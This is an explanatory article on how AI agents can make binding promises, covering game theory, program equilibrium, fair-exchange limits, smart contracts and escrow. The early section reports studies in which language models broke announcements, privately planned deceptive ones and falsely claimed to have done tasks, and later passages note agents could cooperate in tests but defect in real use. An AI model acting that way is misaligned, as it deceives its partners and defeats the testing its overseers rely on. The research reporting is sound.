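# Binding promises between AI agents: escrow, smart contracts and trusted hardware

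## What is a binding promise, and why do AI agents need help to make one?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a language model with tools attached, that plans and carries out tasks such as buying goods, negotiating a price or sharing work with other agents. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Many of these tasks require two agents to rely on each other. For example, one agent may pay and then wait for the goods, or do its half of a job and then wait for the other half.

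A promise is binding when something prevents the one who made it from breaking it, or leaves them worse off if they do. Among people, this is often a court, a reputation or a long acquaintance. Researchers and engineers have proposed technical substitutes for AI agents. Escrow locks assets and releases them only when stated conditions hold. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold assets and transfer them according to the rules in their code. Trusted execution environments are parts of a processor that run code shielded from the machine's operator. An agent can also disclose its code or policy in a way that lets others check the disclosure.

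In game theory, to make a commitment is to bind oneself to a course of action, and a commitment device is whatever does the binding. A commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe that its maker will carry it out. A device that others cannot see or understand may bind its owner without changing how anyone else behaves.

### Why a mere promise changes nothing

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents, A and B, have agreed to pool research. Each chooses whether to do its share (cooperate) or send worthless filler (defect) without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

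| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, A gets one more point by defecting. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Suppose A announces beforehand that it will cooperate. B's best reply is still to defect, whether or not it believes A, and defecting earns B 3 if A keeps its word. The announcement is what game theorists call cheap talk, a non-binding message that doesn't change any payoff in the table. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that better understanding or communication cannot help the players, because they already know everything about the game.

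A penalty can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose each agent forfeits an amount *d* whenever it defects. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − *d* instead of the 2 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields 1 − *d* instead of 0. Cooperation is better in both cases if *d* is above 1. Dafoe and colleagues call a device like this "soft" because it changes incentives, whereas a "hard" device removes the option to defect.

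A conditional commitment also works, and only one side needs to make it. If A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it will cooperate. Even an unbreakable unconditional commitment from A would be useless here, because B would defect and get 3. When both sides move at once, A's condition must depend on something A can inspect in advance, such as B's program, which is the idea behind program equilibrium.

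Language models may not keep their word when they could gain by breaking it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-shot games with groups of three to five players. Each model learned what the players had announced and then chose its own action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two actions, they took individually profitable deviations more than 70% of the time. The researchers had assigned the announcements, though, and a model may have less reason to honour a promise it never made. They expect models would break their own promises too, but this experiment doesn't test that.

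A second experiment had the models write their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, asked three frontier models for a private plan, then a public announcement, then an action, over ten rounds. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned over 90% of their broken announcements in private. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another, so a good record in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Some models treated announcements as binding while others did not, and the resulting gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

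Some promises fail because the agent cannot keep them, even though it has no incentive to break them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to requests such as "remind me tomorrow" when they will not run again until the user next writes. Without tools or information about this limit, four small open-weight models promised to do the task, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, did so in 4.4%, though it also served as the judge. A penalty would do little when an agent is unable to perform, so its partner needs to know what tools it has.

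### When one side has to go first

In trade, the two sides usually act in turn, which creates another difficulty. Suppose one agent sells weather readings to another that buys them for a forecasting firm. The data are worth 5 to the buyer, cost the seller 1 to prepare and send, and sell for 3. If both sides are honest, each gains 2.

If the buyer pays first, the seller does better by keeping the 3 and sending nothing. If the seller sends first, the buyer does better by keeping both the data and the money. Each agent can work this out in advance, so neither goes first and neither gains anything.

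The seller can also take the 3 and then demand another 2 before it sends the file. The buyer has lost the first payment either way, so it still gains by paying any further sum below 5. This is the hold-up problem, in which one side puts in its money or effort first and the other exploits the fact that it cannot take them back. The problem is worse with data, because the buyer can hardly judge a dataset without seeing it, and once it has seen it, it may have a copy.

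Human buyers and sellers have the same fears, and Dafoe and colleagues list credit cards and consumer protection rules among the institutions that help with some of them. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed splitting a large exchange into many small ones, which requires no institution. If the buyer pays for the weather data in a hundred instalments, and the seller sends a hundredth of the file after each, neither risks much at any point.

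The method doesn't work for goods that can't be divided, such as a password, because half of one is useless. And if both agents know which instalment is the last, each is still tempted to cheat on it. An agent that reasons strictly will expect this and see reason to cheat on the instalment before, and so on back to the first. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), later theorists confirmed that taking turns can substantially raise contributions to a shared good, but found full efficiency only under strong extra assumptions.

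### Why giving up options can help

Schelling's essay is the classic account of how an agent can gain by having fewer choices. In his best-known example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. He would now refuse to go above $16,000, so a seller who understands the bet can only accept that price or lose the sale.

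The seller's only way out is to find the third party and pay them to release the buyer from the commitment. A commitment is therefore only as strong as the obstacles to undoing it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the same point about bargaining in general. It says that a commitment that is easy to reverse will not win large concessions, but that if both sides make irreversible commitments that are incompatible, bargaining breaks down and both are harmed.

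A promise uses the same mechanism for a friendlier purpose. Schelling notes that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, without which lenders would be reluctant to lend to them. The right to be sued, he writes, "is the power to accept a commitment". The seller of weather data would also benefit from being able to bind itself. If it could make it impossible to keep the money without sending the file, the buyer would pay, and the seller would earn 2 instead of nothing. Unlike the house buyer's bet, this promise is made to the partner in the deal, so the partner can safely have the power to waive it.

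### Why the usual supports are weaker for agents

The most familiar reason to keep a promise is that the two sides expect to deal with each other again, and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs show how likely another meeting must be. Suppose that after every round the two agents meet again with probability *p*, and that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Permanent cooperation earns an agent 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *p*). Defecting at once earns 3 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is one half or more.

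A shopkeeper in a small town can easily meet that condition. But an agent that can return under a new name after cheating effectively has a *p* close to zero, because its partner can only punish a name that nobody uses any more. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, warn that someone can also run many fake identities at once, which can undermine a network such as an online voting system. An operator can also restore an agent from a copy saved before it made the promise, or swap the model behind a trusted name, so that the good record describes a system that is no longer running.

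Even a stable identity may not be enough when the stakes grow. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that an agent with long-run aims would be honest while little is at stake, whatever it intends to do later. A hundred honest small trades would then reveal little about how it would act in a large one. That seems right for agents that plan far ahead, though it is less clear how many of today's agents do.

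Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities, so a cheated party can sue only by finding the person or company behind the agent. They propose "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to that person or company without necessarily making their identity public. This would restore much of the protection the law offers people. It would not help when the person or company has no assets, or when a sale is worth a few cents, too little to justify a lawsuit.

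### What agents have that people lack

An agent is a program, so others can in principle read it before they deal with it, which they can't do with a human negotiator. But in practice, a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters that even its developers understand poorly. The essay on multipolar scenarios doubts that such systems will be able to work out each other's intentions by inspecting their internals. A short, simple program that controls only the payment is much easier to inspect.

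Unlike a human expert, software can also forget on request. The buyer's agent could examine the weather data, decide not to buy them and erase what it saw. The seller would still need evidence that no copy survives. Remote attestation, a signed hardware report of which code a machine has loaded, can help provide that evidence.

Lastly, a program can carry out a promise automatically, so the agent that made it doesn't decide again whether to keep it when cheating would be to its advantage. According to the essay, the simplicity of such mechanisms is their strength because outsiders can understand them, but it is also their weakness because they handle surprises badly and cannot express most of the complicated contracts that agents might want.

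Most of the technical devices rest on three building blocks.

A **cryptographic hash** is a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A seller can publish the hash of a dataset before the sale, and the buyer can later use it to check that it received exactly that file, but not whether the data are any good.

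A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys, one that the agent keeps secret and one that it publishes. The agent uses the secret key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed that message and that no one has altered it since. Signing a promise makes it hard for the agent to deny later that it made the promise, but does not make the promise harder to break.

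A **blockchain** is a ledger that many computers keep in matching copies. Entries are grouped into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would mean recomputing every block after it. The computers follow a common rule for accepting the next block, usually one that makes cheating expensive. As long as enough of them follow the rule, no single operator can rewrite the record. Some blockchains store programs as well as balances, which lets someone back a promise with money they no longer control.

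### Where the research agendas place these tools

Dafoe and colleagues, writing before language-model agents were common, treat commitment as one of four capabilities that cooperation requires, alongside understanding, communication and institutions. Besides simple steps such as moving first or destroying one's own options, they describe four kinds of commitment device: reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and hardware. They also separate commitments that one party can make alone from those that need several parties' consent. They consider conditional commitments by a single party powerful but hard to construct, because these bind the party to a more complex pattern of behaviour. They are interested in smart contracts and trusted hardware partly because these might support such commitments without a central authority.

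Chan and colleagues, writing about the agents that companies are now deploying, class commitment devices as "agent infrastructure", meaning systems and protocols outside the agent that shape its dealings with others, much as traffic lights shape the behaviour of drivers. They say the core technology may not need adapting for agents. One agent can write a smart contract that pays another under certain conditions, and the other can verify the contract on the blockchain, as two people might. It is harder to handle the many agreements that depend on facts in the physical world, which a blockchain cannot detect. They add that a commitment device built into the agent is weak if the user can shut the agent down.

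Whatever holds an agent to a promise can also hold it to a threat. The bet made by Schelling's house buyer creates nothing of value and only moves money from the seller to him. A ransomware gang that could bind itself to restore the files on payment would probably collect more ransoms. Dafoe and colleagues accept that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. Chan and colleagues worry that agents that learn to cooperate could harm people outside their group, and that an agent could misread its user and irrevocably commit the user's money. Reputation is somewhat safer in this respect, because an agent that wants to be feared for carrying out its threats has to carry some of them out, even when doing so hurts it.

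## What can agents achieve when each promise depends on the other's?

A can make B cooperate just by promising to cooperate if and only if B does. But if B makes the same promise to A, each will do its share of the research if and only if the other does. Both promises are kept if both agents do their share, and also if neither does, so the promises don't settle which will happen.

Some pairs of promises cannot both be kept. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible.

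Mutually dependent promises are difficult because each side wants to react to what the other does, but both act at the same moment. In 1971 Nigel Howard proposed an infinite hierarchy in which the rules at each level respond to the rules one level down. Kalai and colleagues suspect that it found few applications because of its complexity. They instead make each promise depend on the text of the other promise, which exists before anyone acts, rather than on the resulting action. If a shop posts a price and promises to meet any price its competitor posts, both posted prices are already in print, and they determine both selling prices. For software agents, the text can be source code.

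### A program that cooperates only with its twin

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who each submit a program to a computer. The computer lets each program read the other's text, runs both, and uses their outputs as the players' moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

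With the payoffs of the pooled research example, two copies of the program cooperate and earn 2 each. If either player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. The two copies therefore form a program equilibrium, which is a pair of programs that can read each other and where neither player gains by submitting a different one. This requires no penalty or second meeting, and Tennenholtz presents it as an exact meaning for the phrase "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

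The idea predates its name. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard, but R. Preston McAfee had already described much the same program in 1984.

Because these programs cooperate only with identical copies, an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make two of them defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call them CliqueBots and compare a population of them to a war between incompatible cliques. Two firms that wrote their agents separately would have to agree on every character. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone has to write it, and each program on it must accept this one in return.

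### Which payoffs become reachable

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, which depends on each player's threat point. A player's threat point is the highest payoff it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the research example the threat point is 1, because B can always defect, and A's best reply is to defect too.

Players can achieve any plan, possibly randomized, that gives each of them at least its threat point. Each player submits a program that carries out its part of the plan if the others have submitted the same program. If one player submits something else, the other programs limit that player to its threat point. Nobody gains by deviating alone, so the programs form a program equilibrium.

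Mutual cooperation is one such plan, but others are much less attractive. Suppose B always cooperates and A defects half the time. A then averages 2.5 and B averages 1. B has no reason to submit a different program, because it would still get no more than 1, even though it does no better than if the two had never dealt with each other. Mutual defection is also stable, because if both programs always defect, neither player gains by changing its own.

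Economists call results of this type folk theorems. The best-known ones concern players who meet repeatedly, whereas here the players meet once. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to plans in which the players coordinate their random choices. In one of their games, two players compete for something only one can have. If both fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Tossing a fair coin to decide who gives way would give each player 5 on average. If they randomise separately, sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way, so the best equal payoff is only 3⅛ on average, which they reach by each fighting five times in eight.

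The players can toss the coin themselves, without an outsider. Each can submit a sealed number, 1 or 2, under a contract that awards the prize to one player if the numbers match and to the other if they don't. As long as one of them chooses at random, the odds are even whatever the other does. To seal the choice, Kalai and colleagues suggest that each player publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else can tell which it is until the player reveals the factors.

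Their proof uses the same method. Each player submits a proposed plan, a random number and a fallback action. If the plans match, the two random numbers together pick an outcome from the shared plan. If the plans differ, each player takes its fallback action, chosen to hold the other player to that player's threat point. A player can also decline to commit and play the original game. For any finite two-player game, one set of these devices supports every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its threat point. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends this approach to players with private information.

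This leaves the players with many equilibria and no rule for choosing among them. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. The two are unlikely to pick the same contract by chance, but quite likely to if they can talk first. Cheap talk, which is useless in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, can therefore help when the players have binding commitments to coordinate on.

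Talking doesn't guarantee a fair division, though. In a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims to prove that a suitable protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. The plan that gives A 2.5 and B 1 is also efficient in this sense, so efficiency alone would not protect B.

### Cooperating on proof

An agent could work out what the other program will do instead of requiring an exact copy. Barasz and colleagues describe a program, FairBot, that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot is what they call unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

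When FairBot meets another FairBot, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so what each can prove depends on what the other can prove. Despite this circularity, both searches for a proof succeed, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem applies to any proof system that includes basic arithmetic. If the system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself.

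1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose there is a proof of P. Then there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, so the first finds it and cooperates. The second does the same for the first. So P is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the code of the two programs, so the proof system can reproduce it. The system therefore proves "if there is a proof of P, then P is true".
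4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The regress ends at step 4 because of how logicians prove the theorem. They construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove "if S has a proof, then P". It can also verify that S has a proof, so it can prove P, and by step 3 P is true. Therefore, if S has a proof, then P. This statement is equivalent to S, so the argument has proved S, and P follows.

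Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different proof systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 2 instead of the 3 it could have had. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which also demands a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. Compared with mutual cooperation, its principal gains 1 and the other side loses 2.

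A program's behavior depends more on what it tries to prove than on what it does when it finds no proof. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, even though the program looks more generous than FairBot. The proof follows the same five steps, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when this program meets one of FairBot's type, for the proof system they use. The two must take opposite actions, because exchanging the two actions throughout one program's code gives the other program. Since the FairBot type never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects, so it gets 3 and the more generous program gets 0.

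A real program cannot search for proofs forever. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two copies still cooperate if each stops after checking all proofs up to a large enough length limit. Duclaux and colleagues restated this and many related results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the work's approximately 159,000 lines, but the checker would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

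Even with a limit, the searches would take far too long to run, so the researchers prove how each program would behave without running it. Some promises are also hard for the programs themselves to verify. Suppose B's program looks for a reason to defect and cooperates if it finds none. To verify that B will cooperate, A's program must prove that B's search will fail, and that proof may be longer than A's limit allows. How much longer is an open question in logic, and the outcome of some pairings depends on the answer.

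Most AI agents rely on neural networks, which are much harder to read than these short programs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. They propose that agents act through readable code that language models write and interpret. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also tested this approach in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

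### Running the other program and copying it

An agent that can't prove anything about another program may still be able to simulate it and copy its move. If both programs do this, however, they will simulate each other without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

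When two copies meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but eventually one cooperates without starting another. Each earlier simulation then copies the move of the one it started, so both copies cooperate.

Now suppose the opponent is some other program, which cooperates with probability *p*. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with probability *e* and copies a cooperative move with probability (1 − *e*)*p*, so it cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p* in all. In the research example, a partner's cooperation is worth 2 to an agent, and its own cooperation costs it 1. Starting from the 1 that each gets when both defect, the opponent earns

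1 + 2[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] − *p* = 1 + 2*e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*).

If *e* is below one half, the last term grows with *p*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. If *e* is above one half, the opponent does best by defecting, because it receives so much cooperation even if it never cooperates.

| *e* | Opponent's payoff if it always cooperates | Opponent's payoff if it always defects | The program's payoff against a constant defector | Average number of program runs per player when two copies meet |
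|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

A small *e* makes the program harder to exploit but slower to run. Unlike FairBot, the program always loses a little to a constant defector. Oesterheld likens it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In this program, a simulation replaces the previous round.

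*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether different cooperative programs can cooperate with each other. A variation on the FairBot argument suggests that Oesterheld's program and FairBot can. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot, FairBot finds it and cooperates. Oesterheld's program then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so both cooperate.

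Larger groups are more difficult. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − *e*, every simulation starts 2 − 2*e* new ones on average. When *e* is below one half, this average is above one, so the expected number of simulations grows at every level.

The method also requires that the opponent cannot tell a simulation from the real game. An opponent that could tell them apart would cooperate in every simulation, defect in the real game, and collect 3. Duclaux and colleagues make a similar point about testing an agent from the outside, which deters cheating only if the agent cannot distinguish the tests from real use.

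### Letting a third party play

Two agents that trust the same third party can also make their choices depend on each other's without reading or running any code. In *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009), Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators, which follow rules announced in advance and play on behalf of anyone who authorises them, but cannot force anyone to use them.

In the research example, the mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both agents if both authorise it, and defect for an agent that authorises it alone. If A authorises the mediator, B gets 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by playing for itself. If A plays for itself, B loses nothing by authorising the mediator, because the mediator will defect for B, which is B's best move in that case. Authorising the mediator is therefore never the worse choice. This is an advantage over the program that looks for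 an exact copy, which is useful only if the other agent has chosen the same text.

Kalai and colleagues give a similar example, in which each spouse in a divorce can hire a "flexible" lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Neither spouse ever does worse by hiring one than by not hiring one.

Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in a stricter requirement, that no group of players should gain by deviating together. For example, two of three players might profit by leaving an agreement together, even though neither would gain by leaving alone. Equilibria that meet this requirement are rare in ordinary games, but a mediator makes them possible in several more kinds of game.

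### Why promises to pay can fail

Agents might instead promise to pay each other for cooperating. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied this in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005). Before the game, each player makes a binding offer of payments that depend on the actions taken, without first seeing the other's offer. Jackson and Wilkie found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone knows all payoffs and offers cost nothing to make.

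To see why, suppose an agent gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, and the other payoffs in the research example stay the same. A and B each offer the other 2.5 for cooperating. Each now does best by cooperating, the payments cancel out, and each ends up with 2.

But A can do better by changing its offer. It promises to return anything B pays it, and to pay B 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects. B's payment no longer gives A any reason to cooperate, so A defects. B gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. A gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9. B could do the same to A, whatever A offers. Together they can earn at most 4, so they cannot both get 2.9, and at least one of them will always want to change its offer.

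With the original payoff of 3, the same tactic would earn A only 1.9, less than it gets from mutual cooperation. So whether promised payments are enough depends on how much an agent can gain by exploiting a cooperator. The offers fail when that gain is too large because neither agent can make its own behaviour depend on what the other has offered. In Tennenholtz's scheme, B's program would detect that the text of A's program had changed and defect, even though A was offering B 1.1 to cooperate.

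### When programs see only part of each other

Two companies are unlikely to show each other everything about their agents. An agent may know only which family of models its partner belongs to, or how its partner answered some test questions. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies one such case, where each program receives only a single number that measures how similar the two programs are.

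Duclaux and colleagues use a more general model. Each program receives a signal that may fit several possible opponents, and uses it to assign a probability to each. The program cooperates if the probability that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with reaches a set threshold, which they call its caution. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1.

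They tried this with eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, first with full transparency. The equilibria included full cooperation, full defection and a mixture in which both sides cooperated 11 times in 18. To see which would emerge, they simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. Every population they started from a random mix ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of populations with a larger set of ten programs.

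With partial transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly at a threshold. At a caution of 0.8, with signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the signals reflected similarity of code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures assume that proofs of a failed search do not fit within the programs' limits. When they did fit, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

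Eight hand-picked programs are a small sample, and the exact thresholds would probably differ for others. With only partial sight, a program of FairBot's type is also no longer safe from exploitation, because its actual opponent may not be among those it has proved cooperative.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on the choice of programs. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses. Then, if neither player randomises over which program to submit, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players defect. An agent that can display one program and run another can make this kind of replacement, so its partner gains nothing from reading the code unless something guarantees that the displayed code will make the decision.

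## How do escrow and smart contracts enforce a promise?

An agent can rely on the code it reads in a smart contract because every computer that keeps the blockchain runs that code and compares the results. Language models are far too large to run this way, so the agents stay outside the contract and can still cheat. The contract controls only the assets they have put into it, and it enforces a promise by moving those assets according to what the agents do.

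### Why strangers need a third party

The sale of weather data stalls because neither side will go first. Researchers call this the fair exchange problem. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner's *Fair Exchange* sets three requirements for a solution. If both parties are honest, each must end up with the other's item. An honest party must never wait forever, and it must lose nothing of value if the other cheats.

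Two parties who only send each other messages cannot achieve this. Pagnia and colleagues credit the proof to Even and Yacobi, who published it in 1980:

1. Suppose that a fair protocol exists. It consists of rounds of messages and eventually ends.
2. In some round, the buyer receives the message that finally gives it the whole file.
3. The seller doesn't trust the buyer, so it sends that message only if an earlier round has already given it the payment.
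4. After that earlier round, the seller had the payment and the buyer did not have the file. The seller could have stopped there, so the protocol was not fair.

In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986), Richard Cleve found a similar limit for coin tosses, where the damage can be measured. Two computers try to agree on a random bit by exchanging messages. If one quits early, the other must still produce a bit, so each has a fallback bit ready in every round. The two fallbacks are unrelated at the start and usually agree by the end. A cheater can work out its own current fallback, use it to guess the likely result, and quit when doing so favors the bit it wants. If honest computers always agree after *r* rounds, some such cheater can shift the probability that the other computer produces a particular bit by at least 1/(8*r* + 2). With 100 rounds, that is about an eighth of a percentage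 point. Adding rounds reduces this minimum but never brings it to zero.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible without some process that everyone trusts beforehand, even if the network delivers messages on schedule.

A trusted third party makes the problem easy. Both sides send it their items, and it checks them and passes them on. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging digital signatures, in which the third party acts only if someone cheats or crashes.

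According to Pagnia and colleagues, the other parties must know what procedure a third party follows, and it must eventually respond. A smart contract meets both requirements because anyone can read its code and many computers keep it running. The impossibility proofs still hold, but the trusted party is now a program and the network behind it instead of a company. Anyone can also read what the agents send to a public blockchain, so the seller can't give the contract the weather data for safekeeping. In most designs, the agents therefore give the contract hashes and keys and send the goods separately.

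### Commit and reveal

Kalai and colleagues had two players toss a coin by each submitting a sealed number. Agents can do this through a contract even though everyone can read their messages:

1. Each agent picks 1 or 2, adds a long random string, and posts the hash of the two together.
2. Once both hashes are on the blockchain, each agent posts its number and its string.
3. The contract recomputes the hashes, rejects any that don't match, and compares the numbers.

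Without the random string, anyone could hash 1 and 2 and see which one fits.

An agent can still quit early in step 2, because the one that reveals its number last already knows who has won. In the contest that Kalai and colleagues describe, the loser gives way and gets nothing, while the winner gets 10. If a missing number cancels the agreement and both agents then fight and get 2 each, an agent that sees it has lost would rather withhold its number.

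In *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, Bentov and Kumaresan deal with this by making the agent that quits pay the other a fixed penalty. In the contest, a deposit of more than 2 removes the temptation. A deposit of 8 would also compensate the winner in full, since it would get 2 from the fight and 8 from the deposit. For lotteries, they set the penalty equal to the prize. The honest agent may still never learn the result, but it receives the penalty.

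### Payments locked by a hash and a deadline

A hash lock releases money to a named agent only if it posts a secret with a given hash. A time lock allows a transaction only after a set time. Together they form what Bentov and Kumaresan call "claim-or-refund", which they can carry out with just two Bitcoin transactions. The weather data could change hands like this:

1. The seller encrypts the file with a secret key, sends the encrypted file to the buyer and publishes the hash of the key.
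2. The buyer locks 3 in a contract that will pay the seller if it posts the key by noon on Friday.
3. The seller posts the key and collects the 3. The buyer reads the key from the blockchain and decrypts the file.
4. If the seller hasn't posted the key by noon on Friday, the buyer takes its 3 back.

The seller can't collect the money without revealing the key. But the hash shows only that this is the promised key, so a seller could still encrypt a file of random numbers and get paid for it. The buyer needs either a proof about the contents before it pays or a way to complain afterwards. *FairSwap* (Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust, 2018) lets the buyer complain, and the contract acts as a judge that completes the exchange if the two sides disagree. *How to Use Bitcoin to Incentivize Correct Computations* (Kumaresan and Bentov, 2014) describes how to pay workers for computing tasks whose answers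 can be verified.

The same locks let two agents swap tokens that exist on different blockchains. A picks a secret and locks its tokens for B under the secret's hash, with a refund after 48 hours. B then locks its own tokens for A under the same hash, with a refund after 24 hours. When A posts the secret to claim B's tokens, B copies it and claims A's. A's refund has to come later than B's because, if both came at the same time, A could claim B's tokens at the last minute and take back its own before B had time to use the secret.

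The delay gives A an advantage, because B has in effect offered to trade at today's price for 24 hours, while A can still back out. Suppose each side's tokens are worth 100 at first, and by the end of the day B's are equally likely to be worth 110 or 90. At 110, A completes the swap and gains 10. At 90, A lets the swap lapse and gets its own tokens back. On average, A gains 5 and B loses 5. Traders call the right to choose later whether to trade an option, and they normally pay for it, but A gets it free.

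B could charge 5 for the option or insist on a shorter window, in which prices usually move less. It could also require a deposit that A forfeits if it doesn't complete the swap. If the deposit is more than 10, A does better by completing the swap even when the price has fallen. B also has a smaller option, because it can watch the price before it locks anything, while A's tokens are already locked.

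### An escrow, state by state

Most sales need some way to approve or reject the goods. To allow this, an escrow contract is always in one of a few states, and its code lists who can move it to another. Once the buyer has paid in 3, the contract for the weather data could work as follows.

| State | Who can move it |
|---|---|
| Funded | The seller, by recording a delivery (to Delivered). After the delivery deadline, the buyer (to Expired). |
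| Delivered | The buyer, by approving (to Accepted) or objecting (to Disputed). After the review deadline, the seller (to Accepted). |
| Disputed | A judge named in the contract (to Accepted or Refunded). After the judge's deadline, the buyer (to Refunded). |
| Accepted | Nobody. The seller has the 3. |
| Refunded | Nobody. The buyer has its 3 back after a dispute. |
| Expired | Nobody. The buyer has its 3 back because the seller recorded no delivery in time. |

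ERC-8183, a proposed standard for escrowed jobs between agents, uses a similar sequence.

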